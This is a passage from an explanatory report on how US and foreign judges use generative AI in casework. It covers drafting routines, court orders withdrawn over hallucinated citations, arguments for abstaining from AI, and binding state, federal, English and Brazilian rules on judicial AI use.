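| Law and arguments | Legal research, if the tool's training covered a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities; checking whether the parties misstated the law or omitted relevant authority |
| Evidence and filings | Searching and summarising depositions, exhibits, briefs, motions and pleadings; timelines; unofficial live transcripts; unofficial translations |
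| Writing | Routine administrative orders; standard notices and communications; editing and proofreading draft opinions |
| Running the court | Scheduling; time and workload studies; analysing operational data; organising documents |
| The public | Accessibility services, including help for self-represented litigants |

All of these come with warnings. Judges must verify every output, because no known tool had solved the hallucination problem. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Judges should read a tool's terms of service and enter confidential material only if they are reasonably confident that it will stay private. They should take great care with any tool that informs decisions about pretrial release or the consequences of a conviction, and look into how its developers tested it for bias.

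Dixon and colleagues also warn that judges may become anchored to an AI tool's answer, or accept it because it matches what they already believe. Whatever a judge learns from a chatbot comes from outside the case, so the parties have had no chance to rebut it. This is a serious problem for legal research with a general chatbot, but much less of one when the tool works only from documents that both sides have filed.

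The list includes drafting only for routine orders and standard notices. A judge may have AI edit or proofread an opinion, but the list doesn't include writing one. The authors say the guidelines are not exhaustive, so leaving out opinion-writing does not ban it, and some of the authors have since gone further. By December 2025 Goddard was using AI for first drafts of orders, and Rodriguez and Schlegel have described ways to draft rulings with it.

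### Schlegel's ten phases, applied to one case

The September 2025 version of Schlegel's *AI in Chambers* turns these principles into a routine. Phases 1 to 8 take a judge through a single case, and phases 9 and 10 cover upkeep that chambers do between cases. Schlegel wrote the guide with appeals in mind but says trial judges can adapt it, particularly for routine motions with few filings. In *You Already Know How to Do This*, he gave an example of the narrow, responsible use he meant, a British tribunal judge who had used AI to manage a large volume of material.

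Most courts can't afford the enterprise systems he prefers, so the guide also covers ordinary paid chatbots. Judges who use them should switch off the setting that lets the company train on their text, turn on memory only in single-user accounts, and never share a link to a chat. Sealed or confidential filings should never go into a public AI platform.

Rodriguez gave Wu an example that suits the routine well, a motion for summary judgment in a hypothetical age discrimination case. In such a motion, one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. The judge may do so only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial.

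Suppose a company dismisses a 61-year-old sales manager, and she sues. The company blames her falling sales. She says her supervisor kept remarking that the team needed younger people. At trial she would have to prove that the company would have kept her if not for her age. To rule on the motion, the judge has to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find that it would have.

In phase 1, the judge uses no AI. She reads the briefs and the record, does some preliminary legal research and forms a sense of where the case is heading. She might notice, for example, that the outcome depends on whether the supervisor took part in the decision to dismiss. She also decides whether the case is suitable for AI. Doing the first research by hand is especially useful in an employment discrimination case. At a webinar that Butler wrote up, Braswell warned that a chatbot asked for the legal framework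 in such a case may draw more on articles by employers' lawyers, because large firms publish more. She considers this slant harder to detect than a fake citation.

In phase 2, the judge has the tool prepare a neutral bench memo with no conclusions. The memo summarises each side's arguments, lays out a timeline, separates disputed from undisputed facts and lists each exhibit with what each party claims it proves. Rodriguez's prompt would fit here. He would upload everything and have the tool identify any statements "that appear discriminatory". But that prompt collects evidence only for the manager, so a neutral judge would need to pair it with another request, perhaps for every document about her sales figures.

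In Phase 3, the judge tests whether the tool has understood the case. Schlegel suggests asking it for the strongest argument for one side, the best argument against it, and the facts that each party emphasises and the other ignores. The judge has already read the briefs, so she can check the answers. If the tool reports that the company never responded to the allegation about the supervisor's remarks, and she remembers two pages on it in the company's reply, she knows to trust the tool's summary less.

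In phase 4 she writes that mistake down. Schlegel wants chambers to keep a record of what a tool gets wrong and which types of argument it handles badly, so this step mostly helps with later cases.

Drafting begins in phase 5, only after the judge has taken a position. Say she decides to deny the motion because a jury could conclude that the supervisor's remarks reveal the real reason for the dismissal. Schlegel's sample prompt specifies the ruling and leaves a blank for the judge's reasons. He also says judges should not rely on AI to resolve ambiguous legal standards or interpret controlling precedent. If the parties disagree about how much a remark counts when someone else made the final decision, she has to work that out herself and put the answer in the blank.

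In phase 6, the judge refines the draft's style by giving the tool some of her earlier rulings and asking it to match their tone. In phase 7, the tool reviews the draft for overstatements, doubtful citations and missing procedural steps. For example, it might flag a sentence saying that the supervisor "admitted" making the remarks when he had testified that he couldn't remember. In Schlegel's sample prompt, the judge asks the tool to be especially cautious about any legal authority that seems too perfectly on point.

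Phase 8 returns the checking to people. Someone in chambers runs the draft through Westlaw, Lexis or another trusted citation checker to find any invented cases. A person then confirms that the record supports every factual statement, that the ruling addresses every issue and that no cited case has been overruled or misquoted.

Phase 9 is a monthly review in which chambers check whether AI reduced drafting time and compare AI-assisted rulings with traditionally drafted ones. Phase 10, which is optional, is a shared library of prompts that worked, so new clerks don't have to start from nothing.

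The routine is well designed to catch false statements but is much worse at catching omissions. In phase 8 a person checks everything in the draft against the record, but nobody can check a passage the draft leaves out. Suppose a colleague recalls, on page 640 of the transcripts, the supervisor joking about the manager's retirement, and the tool misses it. Every citation in the order could be correct and the manager could still lose her strongest evidence. Her lawyer would usually have quoted it in the brief, but if she were representing herself, she might not have known it mattered.

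Phase 1 protects against this, since a judge who has read the whole record will notice what is missing. But then the tool saves little reading. A judge who reads only the briefs saves far more time but depends on the tool for the rest. Schlegel recognizes part of the problem. He warns that some commercial tools struggle with long records, so he keeps his method to narrow tasks. By that reasoning, a summary judgment motion with thousands of pages of evidence is a poor place to begin. Tools can handle much more text now than when he wrote this, but a judge still can't tell from a summary what it omits.

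Schlegel has also proposed building the sequence into a court's software. In *The Order of Work*, a filing first goes through automatic checks of page limits, deadlines and citations. The process then stops until a person certifies that they have considered the papers and completed an initial analysis. The software then unlocks summaries and a neutral memo, but the drafting tools stay locked until the judge has discussed the case with staff and set a direction. Before the ruling goes out, a model trained on the court's past opinions checks it for conflicts with them.

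This would make the order of work harder to skip, though a hurried reader could still tick the certification box without reading anything. The proposal also differs from the guide in letting a law clerk or a member of the court's central staff go first and certify the initial analysis. The judge must still review the record before setting the direction, but may already have an AI memo by then.

### How the three judges work

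Rodriguez uses AI the most in his casework. He usually begins preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to a tool, which returns a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He may then ask it for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. This looks like the reverse of Schlegel's order, though Rodriguez did not tell Wu whether he reads the filings before or after the tool's summary. He said that he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes".

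In *Judging AI* he wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft any order he filed, and would not for the time being. By April 2026 he sometimes drafted with it, after deciding the case and in areas of law he knows especially well. He also told MLex in 2026 that he uses no AI for adjudicative tasks. The two 2026 statements are consistent only if writing the ruling is not part of adjudicating, and many judges would say that it is.

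His staff must clear any new AI tool with him, run AI-assisted work through the editing features in Microsoft Word and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. His chambers also use Clearbrief, an add-in for Word, to check the citations in his drafts before he publishes them. He is now working towards a generative AI tool for his district that other federal courts could adopt.

Braswell sets a much stricter limit. In her chambers AI does not evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes. She uses it as she uses a law clerk's bench memo, after she has studied the issues and formed a preliminary view, and then verifies what she needs to. Rodriguez's search for discriminatory statements would be hard to fit into her rules, because deciding which remarks "appear discriminatory" is a way of evaluating evidence. He would presumably answer that the tool only finds the remarks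 and that he evaluates them.

She keeps separate accounts for work and private use, and strips identifying details from her prompts. Her clerks may not upload sensitive information or delegate core functions to a tool. Because she doesn't trust a chatbot to recall legal rules accurately, she has uploaded the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and her district's local rules and standing orders to a separate project. She instructed the chatbot there to answer only from a rule, cite it every time, and say when it can't answer. She opposes making judges disclose their use of AI, but she talks freely about her own.

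Braswell sorts tasks by how much she already knows. The risk is low in a field she knows well, because she can spot a misleading answer, and high where she knows little. Yet one of her main uses of AI is to prepare for hearings with technical witnesses, such as digital forensics specialists, whose field few judges know well. This is reasonable because an expert will soon be in the courtroom to correct her. She asks the tool only for background and better questions, and avoids asking it anything the expert is there to answer.

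Schlegel told ABA Journal that he uses AI to search long case records and to summarise testimony with references to the record. He also recommends proofreading as a first use for any judge. Under the short policy he described to Smith and Sanders, staff may use approved products in specified situations and must tell their judge when they do. This reporting rule responds to the two withdrawn federal opinions, but it depends on staff disclosing their use. Schlegel does not want courts to put a similar duty on lawyers.

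He worries more about young users than older ones, because they may lack the experience to see when an answer has missed something. For the same reason, he dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" and prefers to speak of the right human. He says a law licence doesn't prepare someone to use a powerful AI tool any more than a driving licence prepares a 16-year-old to drive a Porsche.

Schlegel's advice on drafting is inconsistent. In phase 5 of his guide, the judge has the tool prepare an initial draft. Six months later he told Smith and Sanders, "I'm not a first draft guy." He wants the judge to struggle with the blank page, because words already on it will influence the ruling. He made exceptions for administrative orders and very simple rulings, such as a line or two denying summary judgment. So in the sales manager's case, a tool could write the denial if the judge gave no reasons beyond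 the lack of proof. If she wanted to explain over several pages why the supervisor's remarks should go to a jury, his later advice would have her write the first draft herself and use AI to tidy it up. Rodriguez might let the tool write the first draft if he knew the area well and had made up his mind.

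## The case for keeping AI out of judges' casework

The argument for keeping AI out of casework starts from the judge's power, because a judge's mistake binds the parties and can deprive someone of a right. AI tools make mistakes that careful readers miss, and checking for them takes up much of the time the tools save. The argument also holds that, however good the tools are, people are owed a judge who has reasoned through their case, and a judge who hands part of that reasoning to software has not fully done so.

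### Who wants judges to abstain

Few people think judges should keep AI out of their casework entirely. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges' decisions matter too much to people for judges to "gamble" on a poorly understood tool that sometimes invents things. His objection would weaken if the tools became better understood and more reliable. Liam O'Grady, a federal judge in Virginia until 2023, told Axios that judges in his time had "pretty grave doubts" about AI's reliability. But he was describing tools that are now more than three years old, and he did not call for a ban.

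The firmest abstainers are judges who keep AI out of their own chambers. About a fifth of the judges in the federal survey formally prohibited their staff from using AI, though some made an exception for legal research products. The best-known abstainer is Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who withdrew an opinion in 2025. In a letter to the director of the Administrative Office, Neals (2025) said he forbids the use of generative AI to research or draft opinions and orders. His ban doesn't cover ordinary research tools, because he thinks nobody can use those now without also using the AI built into them. Even the software his chambers use to check citations contains some AI. He describes the ban as a stopgap until the Administrative Office adopts formal policies for all federal courts.

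### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued over the law. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases the law does not contain. It claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, and it cited statements from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

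The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and he refused the state's request to restore the first version to the public docket. He called the errors "clerical" and refused to explain them further, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). He gave a fuller account only in October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to him.

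Wingate (2025) then disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and had not entered anything confidential. Chambers had posted this early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checking, and Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He had used "clerical" to mean that nobody had confirmed certain information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong. He did not announce a ban on AI, but a second law clerk must now independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

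A skipped review can explain the errors in the original order, but not why the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) notes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Mississippi Today, a local news site, had publicly questioned the citation that same month. It isn't clear whether Perplexity invented *Cousins*, but the fake case survived a revision that chambers made because someone had told them the order was full of errors.

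Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law, and the state appealed to the federal Fifth Circuit. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the panel threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. In his opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job". A second judge joined the opinion, but the third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the order.

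The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. The consequences fell on the parties, since the state could not enforce its law while the injunction lasted, and the plaintiffs have lost their protection and must argue the matter again before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, because Robinson reports that the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. But nobody can separate the effect of the fabrications from that of the legal mistakes, which was the worry behind the question at the hearing.

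### The New Jersey opinion

Neals issued his opinion on 30 June 2025, in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him on 22 July to complain about errors in it, and Grassley (2025), the Senate committee's chairman, repeated their complaints in his own letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It included quotations that did not appear in the earlier decisions it cited for them. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss some lawsuits that they had dismissed.

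Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote, and he issued a new one on 19 August. Grassley complained that the new opinion never mentioned the old one. Neals replied that a footnote did, though it said only that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft.

Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. As in Mississippi, an early draft had then reached the docket before anyone reviewed it. The two judges' letters, dated a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, so their agreement does not independently confirm that AI errors usually get out this way. The letters are also the judges' own accounts of what happened in their chambers. The Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's account of how the errors arose.

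Neals's ban on generative AI is older than much of the coverage suggests. He wrote that his chambers already prohibited its use in research and drafting, but that he had told staff and interns only verbally. If so, the intern broke the judge's rule as well as the law school's. Neals later put the ban in writing and expanded his review of drafts.

### Orders that lawyers wrote for the court

Judges who never use AI can still sign orders that contain its mistakes. In Georgia, a husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after serving his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by published notice. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), a DeKalb County judge signed an order in May 2024 that denied her request and relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's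 lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request and appears to have written the order.

Shahid pointed out on appeal that the order cited fake cases. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 cases cited were fake or irrelevant, including one that she offered in support of a request for attorney's fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025), writing for three appeals judges, vacated the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most the law allowed. When there is no transcript of the original hearing, as here, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Because of the fake cases, the appeals judges could not presume this or meaningfully review the ruling. They made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order.

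ABA Journal slightly overstated the outcome when it reported that the court had overturned the divorce decree. The court cancelled only the refusal to reopen the case, leaving the decree to be argued over at the new hearing. An appeals court did uphold an order that cited fake cases, but in a separate California dispute about a dog named Kyra.

In that dispute, Torres wanted shared custody of Kyra after his domestic partnership ended. His former partner's lawyer wrote to his lawyer citing two fake cases. Torres lost, and the court told him to write up the ruling. His proposed order included the fake cases, which neither his lawyer nor the court caught, and the court approved it. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, the appeals court agreed in March 2026 that the trial court had been wrong to rely on them. But it let the order stand because Torres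 had submitted it himself and objected far too late.

A more serious case reached Georgia's highest court in 2026. In September 2025, a trial court had denied Hannah Payne a new trial in a murder case, using an order that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had prepared. The Supreme Court of Georgia (2026) identified nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Leslie admitted using AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order. She then found 12 more errors, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*. In May the justices suspended her from practising before them for six months, vacated the order, and told the trial court to issue a new one without the fake citations.

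All three orders support the premise that errors in rulings do unusual damage. Mississippi's lawyers spotted the problems in Wingate's order within two days, but Shahid waited 13 months for a court to set aside the order in her case, and she first had to persuade the appeals court to hear her. Payne waited almost eight months. Other orders may well contain errors that nobody has checked for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) covered Shahid's case as the first its author had seen in which a court noted a citation of this kind in a judge's order.

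But a ban on AI in chambers would not have prevented any of the three, because the fake cases came from outside chambers. Looking up each citation would have prevented them. Kelly Lee Ellerbe, a trial judge in Fulton County, Georgia, has lawyers do some of this checking. Under the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*, anyone who uses AI on a proposed order must disclose it and certify the citations, just as they must for a brief.

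### Errors that look right

A fake case is among the easier AI errors to find, because looking up the citation shows whether the case exists. Other mistakes in the withdrawn orders were harder to spot. Some of the decisions cited in the CorMedix opinion were real, so a clerk who checked only that they existed would have approved them. She would have had to read the decision to discover that a court had dismissed a lawsuit rather than let it go ahead. The invented phrases in the Mississippi order are even harder to suspect. Most readers would expect to find "critical race theory" in a law against DEI programmes, so the phrase gives them no reason to check the statute.

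Schlegel told Axios that courts did not give up Zoom hearings just because one lawyer appeared on screen as a cat. But everyone in that hearing could see the cat, and the abstainers worry about errors that people don't notice. Braswell made a more useful point in the same article, that too much attention to hallucinations could distract from other problems such as bias. She wants more education for judges, not abstention. Yet bias may be a better argument for abstaining than hallucinations are, because a slanted summary can pass every citation check.

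LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell legal AI tools, told Wu that their products had improved significantly and that each answer linked to the cases behind it so users could verify them. These links make a fake case much less likely to go unnoticed, but they help with a misdescribed case only if someone follows the link and reads the case.

### What checking costs

Several of the early adopters who gave anonymous interviews in 2025 had stopped using AI for research because checking its output took as much time as it saved. For example, a law clerk might need eight hours to research and write an order citing 20 cases, which a tool could draft in a few minutes. If she then spends 15 minutes reading each case and two hours comparing the facts with the record, she has used seven hours and saved one. If she spends only a minute per case confirming that it exists, she saves most of the day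 but would miss the kind of reversed outcome that appeared in the CorMedix opinion.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate the disagreement. Most of the saving comes from not reading the cases, and the abstainers think somebody in chambers should read them. A faster or cheaper tool would not answer that objection, but one accurate enough that a judge could reasonably skip the reading would. The abstainers would then have to base their argument on the judge's duty instead.

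The premise also does not apply to all of a judge's work. Braswell's plain-language explanations in court need almost no checking, and a timeline with links to dated documents is easier to verify than to build. Chambers that avoid AI still have some checking to do. Wingate's staff now print the cases for every draft, whether a person or AI wrote it, and judges have reason to do something similar if the lawyers before them use chatbots.

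### The duty to reason

The last premise would hold even if the tool never made a mistake. Schlegel accepts a version of it in his social contract, under which a human must decide the case. Abstainers can ask why the human's part should end there, since a judge also has to work out which facts matter, which precedents are closest and how to justify the result to the person who loses. A judge who cannot write a convincing explanation may realise that her decision was wrong, but she is less likely to notice if a tool can write a convincing explanation for either side. Schlegel comes close to conceding this for any ruling that needs real reasons when he later advises starting from a blank page.

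Existing practice makes the premise awkward to apply. Judges have long let clerks write drafts, and in many state courts they also rely on drafts from the lawyers. If the duty to reason forbids a chatbot's draft, it is hard to see why it permits one from the winning side's lawyer, who is working for a client. An abstainer could consistently object to both, but state judges with no clerks would then have to write much more themselves. Or the abstainer could say that human helpers are different because they answer for their work. The Georgia courts could penalise Lynch and Leslie, and a judge can ask a clerk why she left out a case. That distinction is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from the judge's own reasoning to who may help with it.

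### Broken rules and hidden use

The founders' most natural reply to the two federal failures is that both chambers broke rules careful users already follow. Schlegel's routine requires someone to compare every citation and fact with a trusted source before the judge signs, which would have caught the missing declarants, the false quotations and *Cousins*. This answers the claim that using AI inevitably leads to orders like these, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that busy chambers will not follow such rules every time. Wingate and Neals both had review procedures, and both wrote that a draft had gotten past them. Wingate's chambers then missed a fake case while correcting the order.

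A ban also depends on people obeying it. Neals had one, and his intern used ChatGPT anyway. His decision to keep the ban dismayed proponents of AI, Bloomberg Government reported, and his experience fits Braswell's warning about shadow users. If the intern had been free to mention ChatGPT, a clerk might have known to check the research. But Wingate mentioned no ban in his chambers, and his clerk's use of Perplexity also went unchecked. Two cases cannot establish whether a ban leads to more hidden use. A ban presumably also deters some people from using chatbots, but those cases go unreported.

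The reply shows that a ban is not enough, but not that it does more harm than good. A ban's main danger may be complacency, since a judge who believes nobody in chambers uses AI has less reason to look for AI mistakes. Goddard recommends using AI to check for hallucinated cases before an order goes out, as she and her clerks do. A judge who avoids AI can get much the same protection from Wingate's stack of printed cases, provided someone reads them.

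## The case for binding rules and official oversight

After issuing faulty orders, Neals adopted a written ban on generative AI in his chambers, and Wingate required an extra review of every draft in his. Neither judge needed anyone's approval, and nobody outside the two chambers checks whether the staff comply. People who want binding rules object to this arrangement more than to either judge's choice. They argue that because judges hold public power, an accountable body should set, publish and enforce limits on their use of AI.

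People who favour binding rules can still disagree about how much AI judges should use, since an official body could impose Neals's ban on every court or authorise everything Rodriguez does. Neals wants national rules. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence upon the Judiciary* (Loza de Siles, 2025), a national study for the American Judicature Society, recommended steps for courts to govern AI, partly to protect the judiciary's role in a democracy. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Law360 that governance lags well behind the technology, although he also thinks judges have to learn to use it.

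### Who can bind a judge

No single authority makes rules for all American judges. The Judicial Conference, a body of senior judges led by the chief justice, sets national policy for the federal courts. The Administrative Office carries out that policy and advises the courts, but its director cannot tell a judge how to prepare a ruling. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. Other judges decide the complaint and can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

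The federal rules of procedure and evidence go through a longer process. An advisory committee drafts a rule and sends it to the judiciary's Standing Committee. If that committee approves, the draft goes to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and finally Congress, which can stop it. These rules mostly control what the parties may file and what evidence a court may hear, and contain little about how judges work in chambers.

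Congress could pass a law on judges' use of AI, but so far its members have mainly asked questions. Those questions can embarrass a judge, but a senator cannot discipline judges or reverse their rulings.

State systems are usually more centralised. A state's highest court, or a judicial council, can often give direct instructions to the courts below. Ethics bodies have less direct power. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board issued *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025 as general guidance. Ignoring it does not automatically bring a penalty, but under the board's rules a judge who followed it can point to that if a question of discipline arises.

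### The Senate inquiry and the interim guidance

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals and Wingate on 6 October 2025. Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, sent back their replies on 21 October with a letter of his own. Grassley published all three letters two days later, and the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* presented them with his call for more oversight and regulation. Bublé (2025) reported in *Grassley Calls On Judiciary To Formally Regulate AI Use* that Grassley wanted the judiciary to adopt formal AI policies.

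Grassley got much fuller explanations from the judges than the parties had, which is good evidence that judges explain themselves more fully when someone outside their chambers can press them. But a Senate inquiry is a poor routine check. This one involved two judges whose mistakes were already public, and a senator who can make a judge explain how he drafted a ruling on diversity programmes could also use that power because he dislikes the ruling.

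Conrad wrote in his letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) that he had set up a task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff earlier that year. The task force wrote interim guidance on AI, which went out to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order and a month after Neals's opinion.

The guidance covers all federal judges and their staff. According to Conrad, they should not delegate core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI, and they should use extreme caution if AI helps them with a novel legal question. They should review and independently verify everything a tool produces. Whoever uses AI, or approves its use, remains accountable for the work. They should consider whether to disclose that use, and to whom. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved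 tools. Other recommendations cover confidential data, buying AI products and education.

Conrad called all this "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidelines that Rodriguez and Schlegel had helped write five months earlier, which appear in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, open with almost the same phrase, except that they offer "advice". The contents are close too. So the official document differed from the volunteers' one mainly in who sent it. A judge who asked a chatbot to settle a novel question and told nobody would have gone against the guidance, but she would not have broken a rule in it, because it contains none. (She might well have broken the judicial code of conduct, which existed long before chatbots.)

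Conrad said the guidance would serve until the judiciary developed a more permanent policy. There has been no public sign of a permanent national policy since then, and in June 2026 Rodriguez still described a system in which each district decides for itself. Judicial leaders remain interested in the issue. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* reports that misuse of AI was among the most discussed subjects at one of their major meetings.

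The task force was also considering a website where federal courts could share their AI policies and describe how they use the tools. It would have been an official counterpart to JAIC, but open to court staff and limited to the federal courts.

### What the states require

State authorities have gone further than the federal judiciary, though not always on the most disputed part of a judge's job. The table compares three state policies with the federal guidance.

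| Policy | Whom it covers | Main terms | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal interim guidance, July 2025 | All federal judges and judiciary staff | Do not delegate decisions to AI; verify all output; consider disclosure | Suggestions |
| California model policy, 2025 | Staff for any use; judges only for tasks outside their role in deciding cases | Each court may allow generative AI, restrict it or ban it | An optional template |
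| Pennsylvania interim policy, 2025 | Judges and court personnel | Approved tools, for listed low-risk tasks; human review; no non-public information in unsecured systems | Policy of the state's highest court |
| New York interim policy, October 2025 | Judges and staff | Limits on which AI models they may use | In force from the day of its release |

California's Judicial Council ordered trial courts to write AI policies and gave them a model. Courts can adopt the model, change it or ignore it (California Courts, 2025). The model does not cover judges' work on deciding cases. If a Los Angeles judge and her research attorney both used Learned Hand, the AI clerk being tested there, to prepare the same tentative ruling, the policy would apply to the attorney but not to the judge who signs the ruling.

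This gap is understandable because judges guard their independence closely, and a council that could tell them how to reason through a case could influence the results. But supporters of binding rules see the greatest need for them in judges' reasoning, since a litigant who loses her home cares more about how the judge reached the decision than about who drafted the court's routine communications.

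Pennsylvania's policy applies to casework. In their podcast *Can Judges Use AI?*, Leonard and McCormack listed what it permits. Judges and staff may use approved tools to summarise documents, draft some communications and memoranda, and make public documents easier to read. They may also use them for preliminary legal research, if the tool was trained on comprehensive, current and reputable authorities. Courts may sometimes offer chatbots to the public. The condition on research closely resembles one in the guidelines by Rodriguez, Schlegel and their co-authors, but Pennsylvania judges have to follow theirs.

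Bridget McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, which is building an AI arbitrator, so she is not sceptical of AI. She and Leonard see interim policies as training wheels. That is a fair description of a list of low-risk tasks, and it raises the problem of who decides when to lift the restrictions. The state supreme court decides in Pennsylvania, but in a federal judge's chambers the decision may fall to a clerk working to a deadline.

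New York shows how fast a court system can act when it does not need a formal rule of procedure. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025) reported that the courts formed a committee in April 2024 and released a seven-page policy 18 months later, with immediate effect. The courts can also change the policy without starting the process again.

Few authorities require judges to learn about AI. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that specifically required AI training for judges. California's council did not mandate training, but the courts in Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties require it. Arizona has set up training programmes, and ethics authorities in Michigan and West Virginia have issued guidance that judges must keep up with new technology.

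### England and Wales, and Brazil

The judiciary of England and Wales has a single leadership, so it can adopt one approach for its courts and tribunals. In October 2026 it published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The judiciary's leaders call their approach "cautious but positive". AI may support judicial decision-making but not replace it, and any tool must undergo robust testing and have strict safeguards. The judiciary also has separate guidance for individual judges on their own use of AI, last updated in October 2025.

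The position statement, by contrast, guides the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on pilots, training, governance and transparency. This matters because a chambers policy can't do much about a bad product. Even a careful judge who can verify one summary cannot test a tool on a thousand old cases before her court buys it. In the United States, individual courts such as those in Los Angeles and Riverside have had to work this out separately, with the vendor involved. The English statement is a guide and not a law, however, and its value will depend on whether the public can see the test results.

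Brazil has gone much further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a national system that sorts courts' uses of AI by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. The system prohibits some uses, such as using personality traits to predict whether someone will reoffend, and requires extra safeguards for others, which it classes as high-risk. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, served on the working group for the generative AI rules, so she is not a neutral source on their quality.

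Even so, the comparison suggests that binding rules don't necessarily reduce courts' use of AI. Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems for core judicial work, under pressure from what the article describes as the world's highest rate of litigation. American courts have no comparable national rules, and Ferrari and colleagues found that they had adopted fewer systems built specially for courts, which they attributed partly to the fragmented way American courts govern themselves. Judges may be more willing to use a tool if they know it is approved, and some of the non-users in the federal survey were waiting for such approval.

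### The federal evidence rules that stalled

The best-known attempt to write a binding federal rule on AI is about evidence. In November 2026 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving it. Neither of the two draft rules in question would have affected what judges do in chambers, so the report does not show that the federal courts had given up on regulating judges. Conrad had also told Grassley that the committees on civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure had no AI proposals pending.

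The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, under Judge Jesse Furman of New York, took up AI in 2023 because it was worried about a gap around Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. An expert may testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help decide the case, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but a party could instead offer the AI's output through an ordinary witness, such as someone who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Furman (2026) explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such testimony.

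The proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment in August 2025, which applied Rule 702's tests to any "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that software may not need an expert to vouch for it if it merely copies the contents of a phone. But if the police feed the copy into an AI tool that infers who in the contact list matters to whom, she said, the tool is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, said that a judge could currently admit that kind of conclusion without applying Rule 702. Under Rule 707, prosecutors would first have had to show the judge that the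 tool's method was reliable.

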